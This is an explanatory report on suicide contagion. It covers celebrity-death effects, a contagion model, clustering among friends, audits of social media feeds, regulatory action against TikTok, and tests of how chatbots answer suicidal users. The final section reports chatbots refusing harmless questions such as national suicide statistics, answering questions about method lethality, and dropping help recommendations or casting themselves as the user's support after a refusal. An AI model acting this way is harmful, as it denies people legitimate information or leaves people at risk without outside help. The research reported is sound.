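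The same celebrity's death can be followed by a detectable rise in suicides in some countries but not in others. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found more suicides in Canada and Australia after Robin Williams died in 2014, but no significant increase in England and Wales. A shortage of data does not obviously explain the difference, because England and Wales have more people than either country. Careful reporting does not obviously explain it either, because the Canadian study describes Canada's media as largely following the guidelines. Suicides may still have risen in England and Wales, but by too little to detect. A company with users in many countries should not assume that a celebrity's death will have the same effect in all of them.

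There is less evidence on fiction. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only two studies of deaths sound enough to include in their main estimate, an 18% rise in suicides. Both studies looked at young people after the release of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, so they are weak evidence about other dramas.

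### A model of how the rise happens

A celebrity's suicide could lead to other suicides by prompting suicidal thoughts in people who did not have them, or by making people who already had such thoughts more likely to act on them. Shaman and colleagues tried to measure both effects with a model like those used for infectious diseases. It divides the US population into groups and calculates how many people move between them each day.

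Most people are in group B, who are not thinking about suicide. People who are thinking about it are in group I. People enter the remaining group, R, when they die by suicide, and leave it as the memory of their death stops affecting others. The size of R is therefore a measure of how aware the country is of recent suicides, and is smaller than the total number of people who have ever died by suicide.

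Before the 2014 death, the model has about 15.4 million Americans thinking about suicide. Every day about 76,000 of them stop, a similar number of people start, and about 115 die. Two equations describe how contagion affects these numbers:

daily chance of starting to think about suicide through contagion = β × I/N + ε × R/N

daily chance of dying, for someone already thinking about suicide = γ + τ × R/N

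N is the whole population, and γ covers deaths in which contagion plays no part. The model separately accounts for people who start thinking about suicide for reasons unrelated to contagion. The other three letters are the contact rates that Shaman and colleagues wanted to estimate.

| Contact rate | What it describes | After Robin Williams's death in 2014 | After the deaths of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain in 2018 |
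|---|---|---|---|
| τ | How strongly recent suicides affect people already thinking about suicide | Tripled | Rose about half as much |
| β | How readily suicidal thoughts spread between living people | Rose about tenfold | Rose by a similar amount |
| ε | How strongly recent suicides prompt suicidal thoughts in other people | Rose more than a thousandfold | Rose about half as much |

Shaman and colleagues based these estimates on figures for deaths and on weekly calls to the US lifeline, which they used as a sign of how many people were thinking about suicide. They ran 500 copies of the model at a time, and an algorithm adjusted the rates until the results fitted both sets of figures. All three rates were back to normal within two weeks. The number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer, because in this model such thoughts last nearly seven months on average. If that is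 right, a company could end special measures in its feed well before helplines could release their extra staff.

The thousandfold rise was in only one of several routes to suicidal thoughts, and that route normally contributes very little. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Examines Suicide Contagion Following Celebrity Deaths, Opening Avenues for Prevention* instead describes it as a thousandfold increase in the likelihood that a person would begin thinking about suicide. Taken literally, that would mean about 76 million people starting to think about suicide every day.

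The model also cannot show that contagion caused the rise. Shaman and colleagues fixed every other rate at its normal value, so the model could match additional calls or deaths only if the contagion rates went up. They first tested the method on simulated data with known rates, and it recovered those rates well, but this test shows only that the method works if the model is right.

Calls to a lifeline are a doubtful measure of suicidal thoughts, as Shaman and colleagues acknowledge. News reports about a celebrity's suicide often give the number, and people may call because they have just learned it. When the rapper Logic used the number as a song title, calls rose and suicides fell. In this model, those calls would have counted as a rise in suicidal thinking. The figures for deaths were monthly, and the researchers estimated weekly numbers from them, so the evidence that the rates fell back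 within two weeks must come mostly from the calls.

Shaman and colleagues also had to assume how many suicides contagion causes in normal times. They chose 10%, near the top of a range of 0.8% to 10.3% from a study of how many youth suicides occur in clusters. They accept that this is a weak basis, because being in a cluster is not the same as being affected by contagion, and because their model covers all ages, not just young people. The true share could be lower if many clusters form because people already at risk tend to associate with each other (assortative relating). It could also be higher if some deaths lead to others in different towns and nobody connects them.

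They report that adjusting the model's fixed values made little difference to their results, but they warn that the estimates depend on the model's form and assumptions. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose contagion accounts for 10% of the 115 daily deaths, all of it through τ. If τ triples, deaths rise by 20%, to 138 a day. If contagion normally accounts for only 2%, τ would have to rise elevenfold to produce the same 138 deaths. The estimate that τ tripled therefore depends partly on the 10% figure.

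The model is more useful for planning than for proving that celebrity suicides cause other deaths. The evidence for that still comes from the before-and-after studies. Researchers can use the model to compare one celebrity's death with another, and it could one day give early warnings if figures for calls and deaths arrived in days rather than months.

### Do deaths spread among friends?

In *The Clustering and Contagion of Suicide* (1999), the psychologist Thomas Joiner made the best-known objection to contagion as an explanation for point clusters. He accepted that these clusters occur but found little support for contagion as their cause. He proposed instead that they arise because people who are already vulnerable tend to form relationships with one another, which he called assortative relating, though good social support might offset their risk.

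Joiner counted a friend's suicide among the events that can raise the risk for such a group, so the first death can still contribute to later ones. A girl may be at greater risk after a friend's suicide because she has lost someone she loved, even if she isn't imitating him. This still meets the usual definition of contagion, because exposure to his death raised her risk, but she needs company and counselling more than changes to how people write about him.

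In the same article, Joiner called the evidence for mass clusters "equivocal". The pooled results and the Korean daily figures have since made that position hard to defend, though the doubts about point clusters are still more plausible.

People who have lost someone to suicide are more likely to die by suicide themselves. Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020) pooled 34 studies in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt* and found that the odds for bereaved people were 3.2 times those of people without such a loss. Most of the data on exposure to a suicide concerned relatives, who share genes and often a home. For friends and acquaintances, the odds of a suicide or a suicide attempt were 2.4 times as high.

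Neither figure measures contagion alone. The researchers used raw counts where they could, and these don't adjust for how vulnerable people already were. Studies that followed people over time found about twice the odds after a suicide, while one-off surveys found five times, though chance could explain the difference. Hill and colleagues see a hint of imitation in one result, that people exposed to someone's suicide attempt had 3.5 times the odds of attempting suicide. Since an attempt that someone survives doesn't leave others bereaved, this suggests that grief isn't the whole explanation, but similarity between friends could produce the same pattern.

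In a newer analysis that excluded relatives, Gavan and colleagues (2026) pooled 65 papers covering just over a million people, according to the National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?*. People exposed to suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a friend had 3.2 times the odds of having them too. The odds were 2.2 times as high for exposure through other peers, and there was no significant link for acquaintances. They conclude that suicidality can spread between friends and peers.

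The data don't fully support that conclusion. Contagion would be strongest between close friends, but assortative relating predicts the same pattern, because people resemble their close friends more than their acquaintances. Most of the studies questioned people only once. The researchers rated just seven of them as good, and found no link between exposure and death by suicide. Relatives also made up a large share of the earlier analysis, so there is little direct evidence that deaths, as opposed to thoughts and attempts, spread between friends.

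The best recent evidence comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who followed 2,098 Americans aged 13 to 22 for two years. None had attempted suicide before the study began. *Social Exposure to Suicide Attempts May Raise Suicide Risk in Youth* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that those who knew someone who had recently attempted suicide were 2.78 times as likely as the others to later report an attempt of their own. Adjusting for depression lowered the figure only to 2.43, which suggests that the difference is not only due to depressed teenagers befriending each other.

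The medical information service epocrates reports that, in the same project, people's depressive symptoms rose during periods when they were exposed to suicide. Comparing people with themselves over time is a good way to rule out lasting differences between people with and without troubled friends. But it does not rule out a bullying campaign or violent incident that affected both friends in the same month as the cause. The surveys did not ask about conflicts between peers, and participants reported their own attempts.

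Australian researchers have looked for both processes in actual clusters. Hill and colleagues used police and coroners' reports to identify 117 young people in 51 clusters, so most of the clusters were pairs. Half of the young people died within 90 days of the first death in their cluster. The researchers also compared the first person to die in each cluster with those who died later, to see whether they had similar backgrounds and difficulties.

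Short gaps between deaths suggest contagion, and similar backgrounds suggest assortative relating, but neither is conclusive. A shared crisis can also lead to deaths close together, and young people may be most affected by the suicide of someone like themselves. The study included only people who died. To measure how much the first death raised the risk, researchers would also need data on the friends who lived. Ballesteros and colleagues similarly note that reports on point clusters tend to describe the people who died and are not designed to assess risk.

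According to Shaman and colleagues, Davis and Hardy fitted a model to three local clusters in 1986 and estimated that 15% to 30% of the people in those communities were susceptible after the first death. In the model, people can stop being susceptible before they act on a suicidal impulse, presumably because others support them. The estimate comes from places where a cluster occurred, so the share may be much lower in the many places where one death is followed by no others.

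### Telling the explanations apart

A third possibility is that something in the area raises the risk for everyone, whether or not they know each other. *Quantitative Methods to Detect Suicide and Self-Harm Clusters* lists remoteness and economic deprivation among the factors associated with clusters. If the largest employer in a town closes, two pupils who never met may both be living with desperate parents. Each explanation predicts something different about people who are still alive, so researchers need to study those people.

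| | Contagion | Assortative relating | Shared local cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' risk before the first death | Ordinary | Already high | High, like everyone else's in the area |
| Friends' risk after it | Rises because of the death | Rises if some other event affects the group | Rises or falls with local conditions |
| Risk for local people who never hear of the death | Ordinary | Ordinary | High |
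| Data needed | Who learned of the death, when and how | Friendships and distress, recorded before any death | Figures for similar towns, and for the same town in earlier years |

More than one of these can be true of the same cluster. *Identifying Probable Suicide Clusters in Wales Using National Mortality Data* describes a Welsh cluster that overlapped with the early media reports about it, but it remains unclear what started, sustained and ended the cluster. The paper suggests interviewing people who were part of a cluster and survived a serious attempt. They could explain what they had heard and what else was going on in their lives, which death records don't show.

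A strong study would start by surveying pupils in many schools every year about their friends and their own distress. After a suicide, researchers could compare the dead pupil's friends with equally distressed pupils elsewhere who had lost nobody. They could also compare them with friends of pupils who died in accidents, as Ha and Yang did. If both groups of bereaved friends fared equally badly, grief would be a better explanation than anything specific to suicide.

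Suicide is too rare for such a study to count deaths. Suppose 7 in 100,000 young people normally die by suicide each year, and a friend's suicide triples that risk. To observe even ten deaths in the following year, researchers would need to follow about 48,000 bereaved friends. If each young person who died had ten close friends, researchers would have to find the friends of about 4,800 people, which is more than 15 years of youth suicides in Australia. Even without contagion, about three deaths would be expected in a group that size. This is why the better studies count attempts, which are far more common. For the same reason, it may never be possible to say precisely how many deaths in point clusters are due to contagion.

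### Is the effect large enough to act on?

After a famous entertainer dies by suicide, a company has good reason to prepare for suicides nationally to rise by around 10% over the following month, and by more if the entertainer was very widely loved. In the Korean data, suicides rose within days, so the company would need to have its measures ready beforehand. They should cover adults as well as teenagers. Keeping the method out of feeds and chatbot answers is the best-supported single step. Nobody can yet estimate how much of the rise a company could prevent, because these studies counted deaths across whole countries and did not record what each person had seen.

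At the school, the evidence justifies paying close attention to the friends of the pupils who died, because their risk is probably higher than other pupils' whichever explanation is right. It is uncertain how much of that risk the deaths cause, and posts about the deaths may account for only part of the deaths' effect. Hiding classmates' tributes for weeks would hurt mourners a good deal, and would prevent deaths only if the tributes add to the danger, which none of these studies tested.

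## What feeds show people during and after a suicide

Even if posts about a death raise pupils' risk, a feed is responsible only for the exposure it adds beyond what friends would have shown one another anyway. Arguments about feeds often treat three claims as one, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| People see more about suicide during a cluster | What the same people saw before and after the first death |
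| Algorithms amplify it | What a ranked feed showed, compared with what the same users would have seen without the ranking |
| Seeing it causes harm | How people who saw the posts fared, compared with similar people who happened not to see them |

The first claim is close to certain. Evidence for the second is growing, but it comes from outside suicide clusters. Most of the evidence for the third is correlational.

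### What people see during a cluster

Between August 2017 and March 2018, 12 people aged 13 to 18 died by suicide in one Ohio county. The county's suicide rate among people aged 10 to 19 was more than three times the rate of the previous six years. In spring 2018, state and local health officials and the CDC gave pupils an anonymous questionnaire on their school laptops. *Associations Between Social Media and Suicidal Behaviors During a Youth Suicide Cluster* (Swedo, Beauregard and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 9,733 pupils at 27 schools.

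About 68% of the pupils had seen posts about the cluster on social media, and 12% had posted about it themselves. 39% said their school had held a vigil or a moment of silence. Fewer pupils had seen stories about the cluster on a news site (53%) than had seen posts on social media, which is a problem for any plan that relies on careful reporting alone.

There must have been some increase, because nobody can see posts about a cluster before it starts. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody had asked the same pupils, before the first death, what they were seeing. Swedo and colleagues cite an earlier study, done outside a cluster, in which 25% of adolescents had come across stories of suicide on social networking sites, but that study dates from 2011, when teenagers used different apps.

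The questionnaire also did not record how the posts reached pupils or what they contained. It counted a photograph sent privately by a friend the same as a stranger's video recommended by an app, and a kind message the same as a detailed account of a death.

Law and colleagues did look at content, comparing Facebook posts about suicides inside and outside clusters in Australia. They used scanning software to find two clusters, each lasting about two weeks, with 48 deaths between them. They matched each death with ten suicides outside the clusters, then searched for everyone's public Facebook accounts. They found accounts for 3 of the 48 people in clusters and 20 of the 480 others. From these accounts and those of the people's Facebook friends, they collected every public post and reply about the person from the month after the death. This gave them 48 posts and replies about people in the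 clusters and 606 about the others.

None of the 654 posts contained anything the researchers had defined in advance as harmful, such as discussing the method, approving of suicide or dismissing someone who felt suicidal. None contained anything they had defined as protective either, such as urging people to keep going or offering to listen. People mostly wrote about family and loss.

This is mildly reassuring about what mourners write, but three accounts are very few. Even in a random sample, finding no harmful posts among 48 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and this sample was far from random, since 30 of the posts came from a single memorial page. The study also missed private accounts and groups. Its three cluster cases were men aged 22 to 49, whose friends may post differently from fifteen-year-olds.

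The researchers found that posts about the cluster deaths contained twice as many words associated with surprise and disgust as posts about the other deaths, but drew a quarter as many reactions. With so few accounts, one well-liked man or one angry relative could produce either result. The absence of protective messages may matter more to a company. If mourners seldom mention help, an app can list a local service beside their posts without removing anything they wrote.

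### What people pass on after a celebrity's death

There is far more data on the suicides of famous people. In December 2025, Nouri and colleagues published a study of four celebrity suicides that treated each tweet and its retweets as one cascade. A language model labelled the emotion in the original tweet. The researchers then measured how many retweets each cascade had, how fast they came, how long they continued and how much they clustered in bursts, adjusting for differences between the people tweeting.

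| Emotion in the tweet | How the tweet spread |
|---|---|
| Disgust | Quickly, widely and for a long time |
| Anger, surprise | In fast bursts that soon faded |
| Joy | More slowly and less widely, but for longer than neutral or negative tweets in general |
| Fear | Weakly |

Anger, fear and disgust are all unpleasant and agitating, but tweets expressing them follow very different patterns. A rule that demoted all "negative" posts would ignore those differences. A burst of angry tweets may also end before a company can decide how to respond, which is another reason to agree on measures before a celebrity dies.

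However, an emotion label does not show what the emotion was about. Someone disgusted with a newspaper for printing details of a death agrees with the reporting rules, but if she links to the article to condemn it, she also spreads it. The joyful tweets may have been fond memories, but the label is not enough to confirm that.

These cascades are weak evidence about algorithms. People can retweet only what they have seen, and Twitter's software partly determined what they saw, so we cannot use the study to separate the effects of users' choices from those of the ranking. Nouri and colleagues point out that Twitter had few suicide-prevention measures or content filters when they collected the data. That made it easier to see how people behave, but the data are less current as evidence of what an app shows.

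### What it would take to show amplification

A feed amplifies despairing posts if it shows a user more of them than she would otherwise have seen. As a sum,

amplification = share of despairing posts in the ranked feed ÷ share in the same user's feed without ranking.

In a hypothetical example, if 12 of every 100 posts in a girl's feed are despairing, but only 4 of every 100 would be in a time-ordered feed, the ranking has amplified despairing posts threefold. On an app where most videos come from strangers, there is no obvious unranked feed to compare with, so a researcher has to choose another baseline, such as a new account's feed or a random sample of the app's videos.

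Most outside tests measure only the numerator of this fraction. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity that campaigns for stricter regulation of feeds, published one such test, *Pervasive-by-design*, in August 2025. Researchers opened Instagram and TikTok accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK. Over several months, they used the accounts to look up popular posts under hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression. This primed the accounts by giving the recommender systems a record of interest in those subjects.

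In May and June 2025, the researchers watched 300 Instagram Reels and 342 TikTok videos in the order the apps recommended them. They judged 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos likely to be harmful.

Those percentages depend on a broad definition of harm. It covered videos that promoted suicide or self-harm, but also videos about intense hopelessness or misery that might be harmful only when seen in large numbers. Nearly all the TikTok videos were therefore bleak or worse, which is a dreadful feed for a fifteen-year-old, but the 96% does not mean that nearly all of them encouraged suicide.

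The harmful videos TikTok recommended were also popular, averaging more than 226,000 likes, and about one in ten had at least a million. Both apps had added a way for young users to give feedback on recommendations, apparently to comply with British rules. This could make matters worse because it accepted positive feedback as well as complaints. When the researchers responded positively to harmful videos, the apps displayed a message to expect similar videos for 30 days.

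### What a primed account can prove

Primed accounts can test safeguards. If TikTok had a working limit on how many bleak videos it would show a fifteen-year-old in a row, these accounts should have reached it. They apparently did not, and even one clear case is enough to show that such a safeguard can fail.

The test does not measure how often the feeds fail real teenagers. The Molly Rose Foundation says it did not try to imitate how teenagers use the apps and does not claim to know what a typical child with these interests would see. A real teenager who watches sad videos has probably also watched unrelated ones, such as make-up tutorials, and those affect her recommendations too. The test also predates the UK's new rules for protecting children online, so the feeds may have changed since.

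The accounts also cannot show whether the software favours despair in particular or gives everyone more of whatever they watch. To find out, the researchers would need to prime a second set of accounts on football in the same way. If 96% of the videos those accounts received were about football, the software would be narrowing feeds whatever the topic, and the natural remedy would be to limit how many similar videos appear in a row. If the football accounts received a more varied feed, the software would be favouring despair, and the company would need to look for the cause in how it weighs likes, comments and viewing time.

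In its one comparison of this kind, the foundation found that videos promoting suicide or self-harm were about three times as likely to appear in TikTok's recommendations as among the most popular posts under the hashtags. That suggests the feed was more dangerous than searching. But a company may police well-known hashtags more closely than the rest of its app, which would make the hashtags look unusually safe.

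For *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (October 2025), Amnesty International opened three TikTok accounts in France, registered to 13-year-olds. Researchers came across sad videos within five minutes, before they had signalled any preference. They watched those videos, and within 15 to 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely about mental health, with up to half of the videos sad or depressing. Three accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens. An established user's feed would probably change more slowly, because its recommendations would also reflect what the user had watched before.

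A bereaved pupil can prime her feed without meaning to. If she searches for her friend's name, plays his memorial video four times and reads every comment, she gives the software much the same signals as the test accounts did. The audits make it plausible that her feed would then fill with despairing posts, but they do not establish how likely that is or how long it would take.

### What teenagers report seeing

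Surveys cover real users, though they depend on memory. For the Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026), a research company surveyed 1,825 people aged 13 to 17 in British schools that April and May. In the previous week, 34% had seen at least one type of high-risk post about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. Posts about depression were the most common, seen by 26%, while 8% had seen high-risk posts about suicide.

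The comparable total was 37% in summer 2025, before the new rules took effect. The foundation concludes that the Online Safety Act, the law behind the rules, has largely failed to reduce exposure. That is a fair reading of a three-point fall, which could also be due to chance or a change of research company. But the law may still have had an effect, because exposure might have risen without it.

Of the teenagers who had seen suicide content, 59% remembered seeing it on a recommended feed, about twice as many as named users' comments, the next most common place. Again, we don't know how much content of all kinds they saw in each place. Teenagers spend much of their time on recommended feeds, so they will see most content of any kind there.

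The foundation's comparison between apps is better evidence because it accounts for time spent on each app. Among teenagers who spent between 30 minutes and two hours on an app, 30% of TikTok users and 28% of X users had seen high-risk content there, compared with 13% on Instagram and 7% on YouTube. The design of the apps could explain a gap that large, but so could differences in who uses them, if unhappy teenagers prefer TikTok.

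Among teenagers with low well-being, 18% reported seeing high-risk suicide content in the previous week, compared with 2% of those with high well-being. The posts may have lowered their well-being, or low well-being may have led them to watch such posts and the software to show them more. Both could be true of the same teenager, and either way the posts are reaching those who are already struggling.

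### What regulators have found

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). As a regulator, the Commission can demand records that charities never see. It warns that endless recommendations of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image can be harmful, and accuses TikTok of failing both to assess this risk properly and to reduce it.

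Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. This makes the case relevant to a bereaved school, where most posts about the deaths would also be allowed.

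Martin reports that the Commission found TikTok's "dispersion" software, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. A grieving pupil who pressed that button under a video about her friend's death might therefore see fewer such videos for a few days before they returned.

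*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works. TikTok also pointed to its record of protecting users and giving them control over what they see. It can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

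Outsiders cannot yet settle this dispute. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that companies cannot design their feeds to pass, but this also prevents independent researchers from checking its work. TikTok has published little that would prove the Commission wrong. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, in which TikTok accepts that repeatedly viewing permitted videos can harm well-being. The assessment describes the dispersion software but does not specify how much repetition the software allows.

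TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. As Isola notes, those figures are irrelevant to dispersion, which deals with videos that break no rule. Better evidence would be how many similar videos users see in a row with dispersion on and off.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch. This would help the girl who replayed a memorial video because she couldn't take it in, since her replays would no longer count as a request for more. It would help less when someone says she wants sad videos, as the accounts that gave positive feedback did. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals like watch time when they recommend content to children.

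The UK is at an earlier stage. On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok meets its duties to protect children from harmful content, including whether its age checks work. It had reached no conclusion by 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death*. The Molly Rose Foundation wants Ofcom to examine the recommendation algorithm as well. That same month Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports that the Online Safety Act requires at least every three years.

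### Whether seeing the posts causes harm

The Ohio survey is the only one of these studies that asked young people in an active cluster both what they had seen and whether they had been suicidal. It counted suicidal ideation only if a pupil had made a plan, not if they had only had a passing thought. Of the pupils surveyed, 9.0% had experienced ideation during the cluster, and 4.9% had attempted suicide.

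Swedo and colleagues reported the links as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 1.3 would raise a 9% chance to a little over 11%. The figures below are adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, the loss of someone close to them to suicide, earlier suicidal thoughts and attempts, and other exposures such as memorials and news. Margins of error are in brackets.

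| Pupils | What they did | Odds ratio for ideation | Odds ratio for an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Saw posts about the cluster | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.7) | No significant link |
| All | Posted about the cluster | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.5) |
| No earlier ideation or attempts | Saw posts about the cluster | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.0) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3) |
| No earlier ideation or attempts | Posted about the cluster | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.0) |

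The most worrying result is for pupils who had never been suicidal. Seeing posts was linked to attempts in this group, and more strongly linked to ideation than among pupils as a whole. It had no significant link with either among pupils who had a history. This fits the idea that posts about a cluster can start suicidal thoughts in people who did not have them. If posts merely attracted teenagers who were already suicidal, one would expect a weak link among those who never had been.

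But a pupil whose first crisis came that winter would also have had no history. Her parents might have separated in November, and she might have begun reading about the deaths because she was already desperate. The survey asked about the whole school year, so its data don't show whether pupils felt suicidal before or after they first saw a post. Assortative relating could also produce the link, if distressed teenagers have distressed friends who post more about the deaths. Teenagers who have been suicidal may also remember such posts better.

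Before adjustment, pupils who had seen posts had about 2.3 times the odds of suicidal ideation, and those who had posted had about 3.9 times. Adjustment lowered these figures to 1.3 and 1.7, so most of the raw difference reflected other things about these pupils or what else they had been exposed to. A fuller questionnaire might have lowered the figures further.

If the adjusted link with seeing posts is entirely causal, though, posts would have caused ideation in very roughly 150 of the 876 pupils who experienced it (margin of error about 60 to 280). That would be a serious harm across one county, even though most of the ideation would have occurred without the posts. This estimate covers every kind of post from every source. The number of pupils affected by posts they saw only because of a ranking algorithm would be smaller, and the survey gives no way to estimate it.

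In the same survey, pupils who had read about the cluster on a news site had lower odds of attempting suicide, at 0.8 times those of other pupils. Swedo and colleagues suggest that journalists may have been following reporting guidelines, or that pupils were getting their news through social media instead. Few people would conclude from this result that news stories about suicide protect teenagers, and the same caution applies to concluding from the survey that the posts caused attempts.

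Of the pupils who had posted about the cluster, 15% had attempted suicide during it, compared with under 4% of those who had not. Such posts can therefore help identify pupils at risk, whether or not posting contributes to attempts. Swedo and colleagues suggest that some pupils may post as a cry for help and others to find people with similar problems. If so, a company that quietly hid these posts would make it harder for friends to notice the pupils who most needed their support.

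Research outside clusters doesn't resolve the question. *Social Media and Suicide Risk in Youth* (Jaycox, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes the findings on social media use and suicide risk as "complex and conflicting", and attributes this partly to studies that measure only how much people use social media. Such studies count an hour of messages from friends the same as an hour of videos about despair.

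Studies that distinguish between kinds of content are more useful. *Youth Online Behavior Offers Clues to Suicidality* (Psychiatric News, 2022) describes one that examined eight kinds, including cyberbullying, depression and milder material about suicide and self-harm. The study found that what young people viewed may be linked to later suicide-related behaviour. Unlike the Ohio survey, it shows that the viewing came first, but not whether the content raised the risk or a worsening state of mind led young people to it.

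The Molly Rose Foundation cites a 2023 review that found online images of self-harm can have harmful and protective effects, but that the harmful ones predominate. The foundation also says technology plays a role in 24% of suicides at ages 10 to 19. The research behind that figure recorded whether a young person had used the internet in a way related to suicide, which could mean looking for help, so the figure doesn't show that the internet contributed to those deaths.

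An inquest can establish what a person saw, but seldom how it affected them. In October 2026 an English coroner found that suicide-related material a teenager had viewed on TikTok may have influenced her, but could not establish the reasons for her death, according to EconoTimes, which cited the Guardian. TikTok expressed sympathy for her family and said its rules prohibit content promoting self-harm. The coroner plans to send Ofcom and other bodies a report aimed at preventing future deaths. Such a finding is a good reason to investigate a feed, but it does not compare the teenager with similar teenagers who saw something else.

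### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured what an app recommended to people inside a real cluster. The Ohio survey covered a cluster but did not separate recommended posts from friends' posts. The audits did measure recommendations, but they used accounts for fictional teenagers in ordinary months. After a death at a school, recommendations could get worse because half the year group is suddenly watching the same videos, or they could improve if the many tributes from friends left less room for strangers' posts about despair.

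To find out, researchers would need to know what each pupil's feed showed for a few weeks before and after the death, and whether each post came from someone she followed. Pupils could volunteer their viewing histories, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused, and nobody should ask them in the first days after the death. The companies have more complete records. TikTok's review of one teenager's videos shows that it can reconstruct a feed in detail after a death. It could do the same for a group of pupils who consent, and let independent researchers count how many of the posts about despair came from accounts the pupils didn't follow.

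## How chatbots answer suicidal and grieving people

Chatbot conversations are private, so the evidence on them comes from figures companies release about their users and from researchers who pose as people in distress and record the replies.

### How many people confide in chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts that at 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so the same share would now be at least 1.5 million. The share may have changed since, and it depends on what OpenAI counts as explicit. It also leaves out people who only hint.

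Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the past six months, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had done so for company or someone to talk to. In the United States, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the campaign group Common Sense Media, found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) reports that about one in eight American adolescents and young adults had sought mental health advice from one.

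If the invented school matched the British figures, about 730 of its 900 pupils would have used a chatbot recently, about 65 of them for companionship. At OpenAI's rate, roughly one of the 730 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in an ordinary week. The number could be higher in the week after a second death.

Figures on "mental health use" mix different kinds of conversation. A study from August 2026, summarised by epocrates, proposes counting crisis conversations separately from requests for clinical help and from everyday emotional talk. Separate counts would help after a death, when many pupils will want comfort but few will be in danger.

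### What the tests found

Early chatbots often refused questions about suicide that they should have answered. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that the three chatbots were largely consistent on questions that carried very low or very high risk, but varied on those in between. Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not suggest online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal particular methods are.

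*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers found in searches up to December 2025. Chatbots were generally good at empathy and support. They did worst when a user's meaning was ambiguous or the risk was moderate, and they often took several messages to suggest professional help. Chatbots from the leading companies did better than open-source models and many companion apps. No chatbot proactively suggested putting dangerous items out of reach, which is a standard part of suicide prevention.

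In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation began with an explicit suicidal statement, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, in 99.7% of the conversations. In most of their later replies, OpenAI's models also advised users to put dangerous items out of reach, but several other companies' models rarely did.

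The chatbots differed most in how they responded when the simulated user refused help and said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If the chatbot still recommended outside help, the user refused again, up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but in 27% of all conversations the chatbot still recommended it after the tenth. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, which tested whether the chatbot would bring up help again.

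| Chatbot | Urged outside help after a refusal | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked what made getting help hard | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 0% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
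| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |

(The last column gives a share of conversations. The others give shares of replies.)

A good counsellor would not follow any of these patterns. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, but almost never recommended outside help again until the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

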